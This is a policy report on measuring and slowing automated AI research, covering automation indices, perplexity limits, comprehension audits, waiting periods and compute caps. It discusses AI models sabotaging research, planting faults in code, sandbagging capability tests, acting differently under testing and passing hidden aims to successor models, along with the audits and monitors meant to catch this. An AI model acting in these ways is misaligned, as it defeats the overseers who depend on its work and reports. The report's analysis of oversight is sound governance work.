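Another of Anthropic's goals was to get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed on 6 October, ahead of the January 2027 target. The test covered classifiers that block help with biological weapons. This work may make Anthropic's products safer, but it has little to do with whether people can keep control of automated research.

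### Measuring the work that AI does

Developers also measure automation by examining research tasks. On Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Over 90% of the work was rated "AI collaborates" or higher, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

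Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so a change in the models' scoring standards could be mistaken for a change in automation. An auditor could have people rate a random sample of the tasks and compare the scores. Even an accurate index would not solve the problem in the 100-hour example, because 26% of the work might include little of what limits progress.

In September, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, so a task can count as a success even if the agent would have failed alone.

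METR gives different companies' models the same tasks, so its time horizons can be compared across companies. A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes half the time, but only 27-minute tasks 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours and considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks, so there would be no working test for a legal threshold set at a week of independent work.

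Long tasks with a clear answer don't test the ability to do original research either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, had a similar outcome.

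Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the result fits what Chen and colleagues found in their survey of self-improvement research. Training loops work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, while automated researchers produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. The best benchmarks therefore cover the parts of research that AI is likely to automate first.

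### OpenAI's perplexity measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring the models instead of the research. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives results for the company's base models, which have had their initial training on a large body of data but no later training in particular skills. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts the next token in data it hasn't seen, and lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity.

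| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The last column is a conversion that assumes OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The changes look small, yet Pachocki links them to large jumps in ability. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they've reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

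A perplexity limit would apply at the same point whether people, chips or AI had produced the improvement, so no one would need to determine which had. The developer could also measure perplexity during training, before anyone used the model to build another. But Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

He acknowledges several weaknesses. Companies use different training and test data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Perplexity also misses progress after the initial training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A limit on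 perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

OpenAI took its figures from its internal code, which outsiders cannot use to check them. A regulator would need a secret test set that every developer could run but none could train on. The regulator would also have to account for differences in how models split text into tokens, since these affect the score.

OpenAI's scores improved sharply in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. METR reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, but METR and OpenAI also measured different things over different periods, and METR didn't investigate OpenAI's claim.

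### When improvement feeds on itself

A doubling in speed doesn't reveal whether progress will keep accelerating. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a reproduction number for this, which works rather like the one for an epidemic. It measures whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or a smaller improvement in the next development cycle:

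*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's ability could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effects of improvements grow from cycle to cycle if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Suppose one unit of improvement could raise research productivity by 40%, but the company's process lets only half of that gain through, so productivity rises by only 20%. If the same improvement also makes further progress 25% harder, *R* is 20/25, or 0.8, and the effect fades. If the company then reorganises its testing so that three-quarters of the gain gets through, *R* rises to 30/25, or 1.2, although the model is no more capable than before. The change would not affect whether the model meets a threshold based on its abilities.

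More chips or staff make progress faster, but in Burtsev's basic model they don't change *R*. A company can therefore improve very quickly with *R* below 1, or pass 1 with little visible effect. Suppose *R* is 1.2, as in the example, and an improvement takes six months to start helping build its successor. In Burtsev's equations, the effect of an extra improvement then grows by only about 4% a year if the company advances by one unit a year, and by about 13% if it advances by four. METR's range for Anthropic's speedup, from 1.3 to 3, is far too wide to reveal changes that small.

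To estimate *R* directly, researchers would have to trace particular improvements into later models and separate their effects from those of everything else that changed. They would need data from several development cycles. If each cycle took six months, observing three might take 18 months, and the company would have built three new generations by then. A mandatory wait before a new model may help build the next would make the measurement take even longer. In Burtsev's model, such a wait slows the amplification but doesn't bring *R* below 1.

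Assessing one company at a time can also miss self-amplification between companies, which no company threshold in use would detect. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work, so neither is self-amplifying alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the combined figure is 1.1 and the pair is self-amplifying.

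Burtsev's numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. He also shows that amplification can end as research becomes harder. His model is more useful for deciding what regulators should ask companies to record: how much AI improves later research, how much of that benefit reaches the next AI model, and how long each cycle takes.

### Doubts about red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers about these risks in August and September 2025, and published the results in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues report that 14 of the 25 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but that researchers were sceptical about defining workable red lines for it. One warned that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people fear.

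The measures above support this. The share of code is concrete but a poor measure of speed. Burtsev's number is close to what people fear, but nobody can yet measure it in time. Twenty-five people can't represent the whole field, but their doubts deserve attention because many of the obvious measures have already run into problems.

A regulator could use several imperfect signals and set a lower bar for closer inspection than for a halt. If Claude's lead share, the capability index and perplexity all moved sharply, an inspector would have good reason to ask for records, even if no single figure proved that AI was responsible.

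### What counts as human approval?

Another option is to regulate people's role in AI research instead of its speed. In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for a rule that an AI system may copy or improve itself only with people's explicit approval and help. Such a rule is easy to write, but a company could easily satisfy it with just a signature. If Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code as before but spent the same time reading it, they could read only an eighth of it as carefully as before.

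*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025), by Clymer, Duan and colleagues, tries to specify what the rule should require. It recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does the work. It also recommends that they detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. Finally, it recommends that developers quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research, and protect critical software from theft by people or AI.

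An inspector could check most of these. The regulator could use computing logs to see who started a training run, and could test whether the company's monitors noticed a staged violation. Chan and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar drill, in which an AI system tries to sabotage research so that the company can see whether its oversight catches it. The duty to "understand" is harder to check, but in October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed a way to do it.

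In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it without letting them consult AI. The format resembles an oral thesis defence. Between them, the contributors must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process they followed, and they must be familiar with the main findings. They needn't explain the causes of the model's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

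If they fail, they have to stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until they can show they understand it. They can appeal. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything and could force it to withdraw earlier releases.

Some evidence suggests that developers' understanding is declining. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They also cite randomised experiments in which people who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well and, on average, didn't work much faster. An OpenAI researcher has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

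Comprehension has two advantages over acceleration as a legal target. Auditors don't need a baseline from 2024 or a theory of what caused the speedup, and a failure leads to a specific remedy. They would need to work inside the company and understand the research themselves, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to embed outside evaluators, who could do some of this work.

Random audits are better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at catching sabotage, because they are more likely to find common problems than rare ones. If a company's staff fail to understand 10% of their projects, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If an AI system has hidden a fault in one project out of 1,000, the same 20 audits have a 2% chance of selecting it. Even if an audit did select that project, the staff responsible might explain the design correctly without noticing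 the fault, particularly if it lay in the parameters of the trained model.

Audits of staff understanding also wouldn't limit speed directly. A team could understand every change and still double its pace, which would meet Anthropic's threshold without failing an audit. But a strict standard would limit research to the speed at which people can learn, so a company racing its competitors would have a reason to loosen the standard. Bodkin and colleagues let a single contribution include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. A company could bundle its work into a few enormous contributions and prepare its staff to explain the outline of each, unless the auditor had the power to decide where each contribution ended.

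## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

A waiting period would delay research for a set time, whereas comprehension audits would slow it only to the speed at which people can learn. Amodei called for a waiting period in US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026.

### The two essays

Amodei had first called for a slowdown on 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build more AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

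He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

The November essay sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Evaluators would work inside each company. The fourth principle is the waiting period, which Amodei calls a speed limit. The fifth is controlling the pace of frontier development more generally,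 for which he favours blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

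He wants it to prevent full RSI, but a wait alone wouldn't do that. After 90 days, a company could let the new model build its successor with no human involvement. The rule would limit how often this could happen, and people would still have to use the time to study the model.

### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the new model for research meant to make later ones more capable, though work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

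Anthropic has also delayed the initial training, or pretraining, of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, or later if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

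Outsiders can't confirm much of this. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough for training to start. Anthropic had already told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it had put off pretraining by more than a month.

That earlier disclosure makes the delay somewhat more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. But a statement to investors doesn't show how long the delay was or what it achieved, and it is no evidence that Anthropic is keeping to its 14-day rule.

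### What the wait delays

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. Without a waiting period, its researchers could ask the model on 2 March to write training code, design experiments or produce data for the next model. Under a 60-day rule, they would have to use older models for that work until the end of April.

During the wait, people and older models could continue their research, and the company could keep using its chips. It could also sell the new model, unless another rule prevented it. The public might therefore use a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build a successor, whereas usually the researchers would use it first.

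If the waiting period applied only to the company that made the model, a rival could buy access on launch day and use the model for research that its maker wasn't yet allowed to do. To prevent this, the law would have to cover every frontier developer's use of the model, including use through contractors.

Companies could also prepare for the end of the wait by having older models plan hundreds of experiments, then giving those plans to the new model on day 61. That would recover some of the lost time, though the older models would have done the planning.

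During the waiting period, evaluators could check whether the new model had hidden aims, would sabotage research, or behaved differently when it suspected it was being tested. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which fits comfortably within 60 days but not within Anthropic's 14.

The law would also need to give the evaluators' findings some effect. If they discovered on day 59 that the model was planting faults in code, and the wait simply expired, the company could start using the model two days later. A statute would have to specify whether the agency could extend the wait for that model or only change the standard period for everyone.

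### Why two months isn't half of four

If a company produces a new model every four months, a two-month wait would lengthen the cycle to six months only if research stopped during the wait.

Suppose instead that the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did. Without a wait, the company spends four months at the faster speed, doing work that would have taken 4.8 months with the old model. With a two-month wait, it does the first two months of that work at the old speed. The remaining 2.8 months of work takes 2.8/1.2, or about 2.3 months, with the new model. The whole cycle then takes about 4.3 months, only ten days longer than without the wait.

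If the wait lasts *w* months and the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, the wait adds *w*(1 − 1/*s*) months to a cycle that would otherwise last at least *w* months.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Time added by a two-month wait | Length of a four-month cycle with the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | about 6 days | 4.2 months |
| 1.2 times | about 10 days | 4.3 months |
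| 1.5 times | about 20 days | 4.7 months |
| 2 times | about 1 month | 5 months |
| 5 times | about 7 weeks | 5.6 months |

The wait therefore has little effect if each model helps research only slightly more than the last, and a much larger effect if self-improvement takes off. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen can support a rule they expect to have little effect.

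A waiting period also has a greater effect when a developer finishes new models before the wait on an earlier one ends. METR's November report covered three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. If the first had finished on 31 July, a 90-day wait would have ended on 29 October, and researchers would have had to build both of its successors with help only from models older than the first.

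### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these measures would slow progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives results for two milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human researchers. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
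|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland reports only that the six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay happens once, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods before the run starts, so the model may be better than one trained in November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be substantial commercially, and the security work is valuable anyway, but Anthropic's short wait would slow progress more if the company continued it.

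The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls that assumption generous. Amodei's version covers only significantly better models, so it would probably cause less delay.

All these figures are medians from wide distributions, and the underlying forecast depends heavily on assumptions about how AI research works. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a related model in which AI learns more slowly to judge whether a good test result reflects real value, a skill that is hard to teach because nobody can score it quickly. This moves the date at which AI surpasses top experts in almost everything from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month delay is far larger than the modelled effect of any of the waiting periods, so the estimates are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

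Even on the generous assumption, a wait of 60 to 90 days gains two to five months. Amodei wrote in September about the benefits of an extra year or two. Unless the agency made the wait much longer, most of that time would have to come from his other principles.

### Only models from nine months ago

The AI Futures Project suggests a longer wait as one of several options. Companies could use a model for AI research only after some period, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. With a nine-month wait, Anthropic's researchers in early December 2026 could have used Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that February, but not Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2.

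The nine-month rule would apply to every model, whether or not it was much better than the last, so regulators would need to establish a date rather than judge whether an improvement was "significant". The rule would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging research could work on its successor and pass on its own aims.

The AI Futures Project expects a waiting period to allow faster progress at lower levels of capability than limits on computing power would, and slower progress at higher levels. This is desirable if the later stages are more dangerous, but the rule might do little in the first few months, when older models are nearly as useful as new ones.

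elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, discuss another version. Researchers could use a new model if it was no more capable than those the company had nine months earlier. That would allow cheaper models and security updates, but regulators would have to measure capability again. Alternatively, a "freeze" would set a fixed level of capability and bar any model above it from AI research, for however long the freeze lasted. They slightly favour caps on research computing over either approach, but think a combination would work best.

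Lifland would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

Their main disagreement is therefore over how much time safety research needs. If it needs one or two years, a long wait and good testing might provide much of that time. If it needs ten, neither 90 days nor nine months is nearly enough, and other countries would have to slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that restricting AI's use in research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

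### Which models have to wait?

Developers may keep training a model and save a slightly better checkpoint every few weeks. Suppose the law defines "significantly better" as a gain of more than five points on an index, and a company adds one point with each update. If the law compares each version only with the one before, no update triggers the waiting period, even though the model is ten points better after ten updates.

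To close this gap, the law could compare each version with the last one that had completed the waiting period. The sixth update would then have to wait, but the company could still benefit immediately from the first five, so the threshold would need to be fairly low. It would also need to be larger than the random variation in test scores, or a company might have to wait because of a lucky result.

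A company could deliberately hold down a model's scores on tests of research ability, for example by training it to do badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of deception.

When the waiting period starts also matters. Anthropic's trial covers the 14 days "after training", but a model may already be useful while it is still in training. A company could save a strong version halfway through, use it for research, and argue that the wait hadn't started. It could also declare training finished, let the 60 days pass, and then make the model much better with more reinforcement learning. The law should bar any research use before the wait begins, and restart the wait after a significant change to the model.

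A waiting period for models wouldn't cover gains from better tools, such as a new scaffold, but extending the rule to all software that helps an AI system would cover much of a developer's ordinary work.

### Safety work and capability work

Anthropic exempts safety work for good reason. If only capability researchers had to wait, safety researchers would have the best model to themselves for a while and could use it to look for faults in its behaviour or design better monitoring.

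But the same research can improve both safety and capabilities. Anthropic says it is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments to make its models better aligned, and this work may also make them more capable. A method that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning can help people detect deception and help the model get more answers right. If Anthropic used a new model for either task on day three of the waiting period, it could honestly call the work safety research while also speeding up development of the next generation of models.

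Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work in its own trial. An outside evaluator could decide instead, as Amodei suggests, but would often know less about the research than the people asking for the exemption.

The AI Futures Project has a different proposal for safety research in general, which is to make companies publish it. A company that used its safety allowance to improve capabilities would then pay the full cost of the work but have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors could let companies keep some details secret, such as a model's design, but would check that they published any advances in capability.

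A waiting-period law could allow early use of a new model only for research that the company agrees to publish. This condition would suit many studies of a model's behaviour but not security work, because nobody should publish a list of 18,000 flaws before fixing them. Companies might also keep their most realistic experiments out of the scheme to avoid revealing production code, which would make the published safety research less useful.

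If exemptions prove too complicated or too easy to abuse, the AI Futures Project would drop them. Testers would still need access to the new model, or the wait would defeat its purpose. A narrow exemption could cover testing the new model and monitoring its use, but not asking it to do research. Other safety researchers would use older models until the wait ended.

### How an outsider would see a breach

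A breach of the waiting period wouldn't be visible from outside the company. In September, Amodei cited the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, as a model for limiting self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles, but *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, objects that a data centre looks the same whether a model there is training its successor or answering questions about recipes.

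An inspector would therefore need the company's records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log each job's computing time and details such as its user, model and data. The scheme is mainly for verifying limits on research computing, but they also discuss using it for waiting periods. If the log showed a restricted model writing code for the pretraining team on day 20, the inspector would have strong evidence of a breach.

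Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for a limit on total computing power, but it is less reassuring for a ban on a particular use, because a researcher who asks a new model for a better training method may gain something important while using very little computing power.

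According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was helping with research mainly as an assistant rather than working autonomously. An inspector would therefore have to look for a vast number of small requests as well as large automated projects. Blocking access in advance would be easier. During the wait, only a short list of approved people and systems could use the model, and the company would log every request. The inspector could examine the approved use and test whether an unapproved employee could gain access.

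If an approved safety researcher told a colleague about a useful idea the model had suggested, the logs wouldn't show it. Such a breach would probably be discovered only if a whistleblower reported it, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act wouldn't protect that whistleblower.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei would address many of these problems by putting outside evaluators in the company permanently, with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone checks the 14-day wait.

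METR's work at Anthropic between August and October offers some evidence that such evaluators could discover things that readers of a company's public reports can't. That work was separate from the new programme, ETV Bharat reports. METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

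Even with that access, METR struggled to interpret what it found. Its view of what might slow Anthropic down over the next year changed several times during the study. Checking a waiting period should be easier, because evaluators would need to know who used the model, when and for what, but wouldn't have to estimate how much AI had sped up research. They would still need to be there throughout the wait, because a review months later might miss unlogged uses.

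METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions meant the public had to trust METR's judgement in the study more than was ideal. For a waiting period, evaluators could publish a simple finding, such as whether the company had complied and how many exemptions it had used, without revealing how it trained the model, and send the evidence to the regulator.

Supervisors embedded in banks usually work for a public authority with legal powers. Anthropic had invited METR, and an invited evaluator may hesitate to report a minor breach. A law could give embedded evaluators the same rights that the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs to access the company and report directly to the government, so that a company couldn't end an awkward inquiry by asking them to leave.

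### Who would benefit from the rule?

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which had just listed its shares in an $81 billion offering, can afford testing, embedded evaluators and a long wait, but that these are much harder on a smaller company trying to reach the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly thinks that if rules apply only to companies with many lawyers, those companies will write the rules and keep others out.

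The effect of the waiting period depends a lot on how the law defines "significantly greater capabilities". If the law compares a model with the same company's previous one, a challenger would have to wait after every big step, even while it was far behind the leaders. If it compares the model with the best in the industry, the challenger could catch up without waiting, and the rule would mostly slow the leaders. The second definition would protect incumbents much less, but it would let several companies reach a dangerous level together before any of them had to wait.

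Amodei's position may also be less settled than the essay suggests. Tech Trenches notes that he names no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. He now says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. But Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

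Le Pogam also worries about officials, and says that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the people who would hold the kill switch. This concern is more than theoretical, because the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, taking it off the market without publishing its evidence. If an agency could extend the waiting period without limit, it could quietly keep one company behind its competitors.

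Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, and the same protection could apply to extensions of the waiting period. Congress could set a maximum period, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal. A standard wait for every frontier company would be harder to abuse than separate decisions about each model. But if one company's model were found to be sabotaging the company's research, the agency would need to stop that model without making other companies wait.

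## Caps on computing power, at home and by treaty

A waiting period controls which models a company's researchers may use, but doesn't limit how many chips they use. A company could obey the rule and still use most of its growing number of data centres to develop its next model. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen, writing for the AI Futures Project, proposed an AI R&D compute cap, which would let a company use only a set share of its computing power to make its models more capable.

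### What counts towards the cap

The cap covers experiments on algorithms and data, training runs, and the production or filtering of training data. It also covers the chips that run a company's own AI agents when those agents help with this work. Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts in full, so auditors wouldn't have to decide what a project was mainly for. But a safety team whose methods also made models more capable would have to compete with capability researchers for the same small allowance.

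The cap doesn't cover serving customers, since answering a customer's question doesn't usually improve the next model. But if a company saves the conversation and trains on it, Dean and Larsen count the computing power behind it as capabilities work. A company could also let an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project took a blunter approach in an August version of the proposal, under which companies would agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from anyone.

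The August version set minimums instead of a maximum. Companies would have had to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The November version gives companies more choice about what to do with the chips they can't use for capabilities.

### An example

Dean and Larsen illustrate the cap with an imaginary company that has to reduce its capabilities work to 20% of its computing power.

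| Use of computing power | Before the cap | Under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer conversations later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total counted as capabilities work** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Serving other customer requests | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

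The company has to move 46% of its computing power from research to other uses, mostly serving customers. Companies can sell that service, which makes the cap easier for them to accept than a pause. They would earn less from it if the market couldn't absorb nearly three times as much service.

Research would slow by less than the cut in computing power. In Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, research speed depends on computing power raised to the power 0.45. Reducing the share of computing power used for research from 66% to 20% would therefore leave research at about 58% of its earlier speed, if the company's researchers stayed as productive as before. They probably wouldn't, because the AI agents that help them also run on the capped chips. If the total research labour of people and agents fell by the same proportion as computing power, research would run at 30% of its earlier speed.

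A percentage cap also loosens as the company grows. If this company tripled its chips in a year, 20% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as it used for capabilities before the cap. The regulator could lower the percentage each year or limit the absolute amount. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof favours a hard limit on a company's total research computing, with a progressive tax below it. The tax would give companies a reason not to use their whole allowance.

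Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the time to set up a more durable system, such as an international agreement.

The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure what models can do and adjust the companies' shares accordingly. The difficulty of measuring capability would matter less here than it does for a legal threshold. A bad test would make the cap somewhat too loose or too tight, but it could let a dangerous model escape a threshold rule completely.

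### Auditing the chips

Auditors would need the same job logs to check the cap as they would to check a waiting period. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them.

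Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities work. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing power classed this way actually went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, though the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

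Even with Dean and Larsen's extra safeguards, an error of about 6% would remain, so lawmakers would have to set the cap below the level they wanted. If the error means 6% of all of a company's computing power, one that reported 15% under a 15% cap might really be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows.

The report would at first be part of the risk framework that California's SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want to move it as soon as possible into a document where false statements carry heavier liability, such as a company's financial reports. A chief executive who might be personally embarrassed or sued would have good reason to check the figures, but that wouldn't expose a scheme that staff had also hidden from the chief executive.

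Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every method of slowing AI needs verified accounts of how companies use their computing power. A company required to keep a new model out of research for 90 days could still use it for research in a data centre that the auditors don't know about. A hidden data centre would also let it evade a ban on large training runs or a duty to monitor agents. Congress could therefore require the accounts before it chose a cap, and would learn from them how much computing power companies actually use for research.

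Lifland also warns against delaying only training runs. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company could use them all at once when the run started. A rival might also steal them before then. Anthropic's six-week delay has this weakness, since the company's smaller-scale research hasn't stopped, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A compute cap would slow smaller experiments as well as the final run.

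### Limiting an input or judging the danger

A cap on computing power applies equally to a careful company and a reckless one. The main alternative is to make companies submit a safety case and stop them if outside reviewers don't find it convincing. Amodei's fifth principle would similarly block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Hours after he published it, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. Both proposals would regulate the model rather than the number of chips.

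The AI Futures Project now promotes a cap, but in August it argued well for safety cases. If auditors catch a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor, the company should withdraw that model until it has a remedy. Slowing all its research would be a poor substitute. Safety cases would also give companies a reason to pay for better monitoring or choose a safer but less efficient training method, since either would help them win approval.

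Safety cases could also produce the delay at a better time. A constant cap causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have the delay later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models can help more with safety research.

Reviewers would need a limit on how much risk a company could take. The AI Futures Project gives an example with assumed numbers, in which unregulated companies take a year and a half to get from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. In this example, safety cases could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, each could then run a risk of roughly 1% a month.

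The arithmetic is about right, since three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would together run a 42% risk. US aviation regulators limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, and the project recognises that its own limit is enormously high by that standard. It allows so much risk because it assumes that other countries won't slow down.

Westover (2026) takes the opposing view in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that a rule which blocks only dangerous deployments overlooks other dangers. A company that has never built a dangerous model may still discover a research method that others could steal and use to build one. The rule may also take effect too late, which he compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

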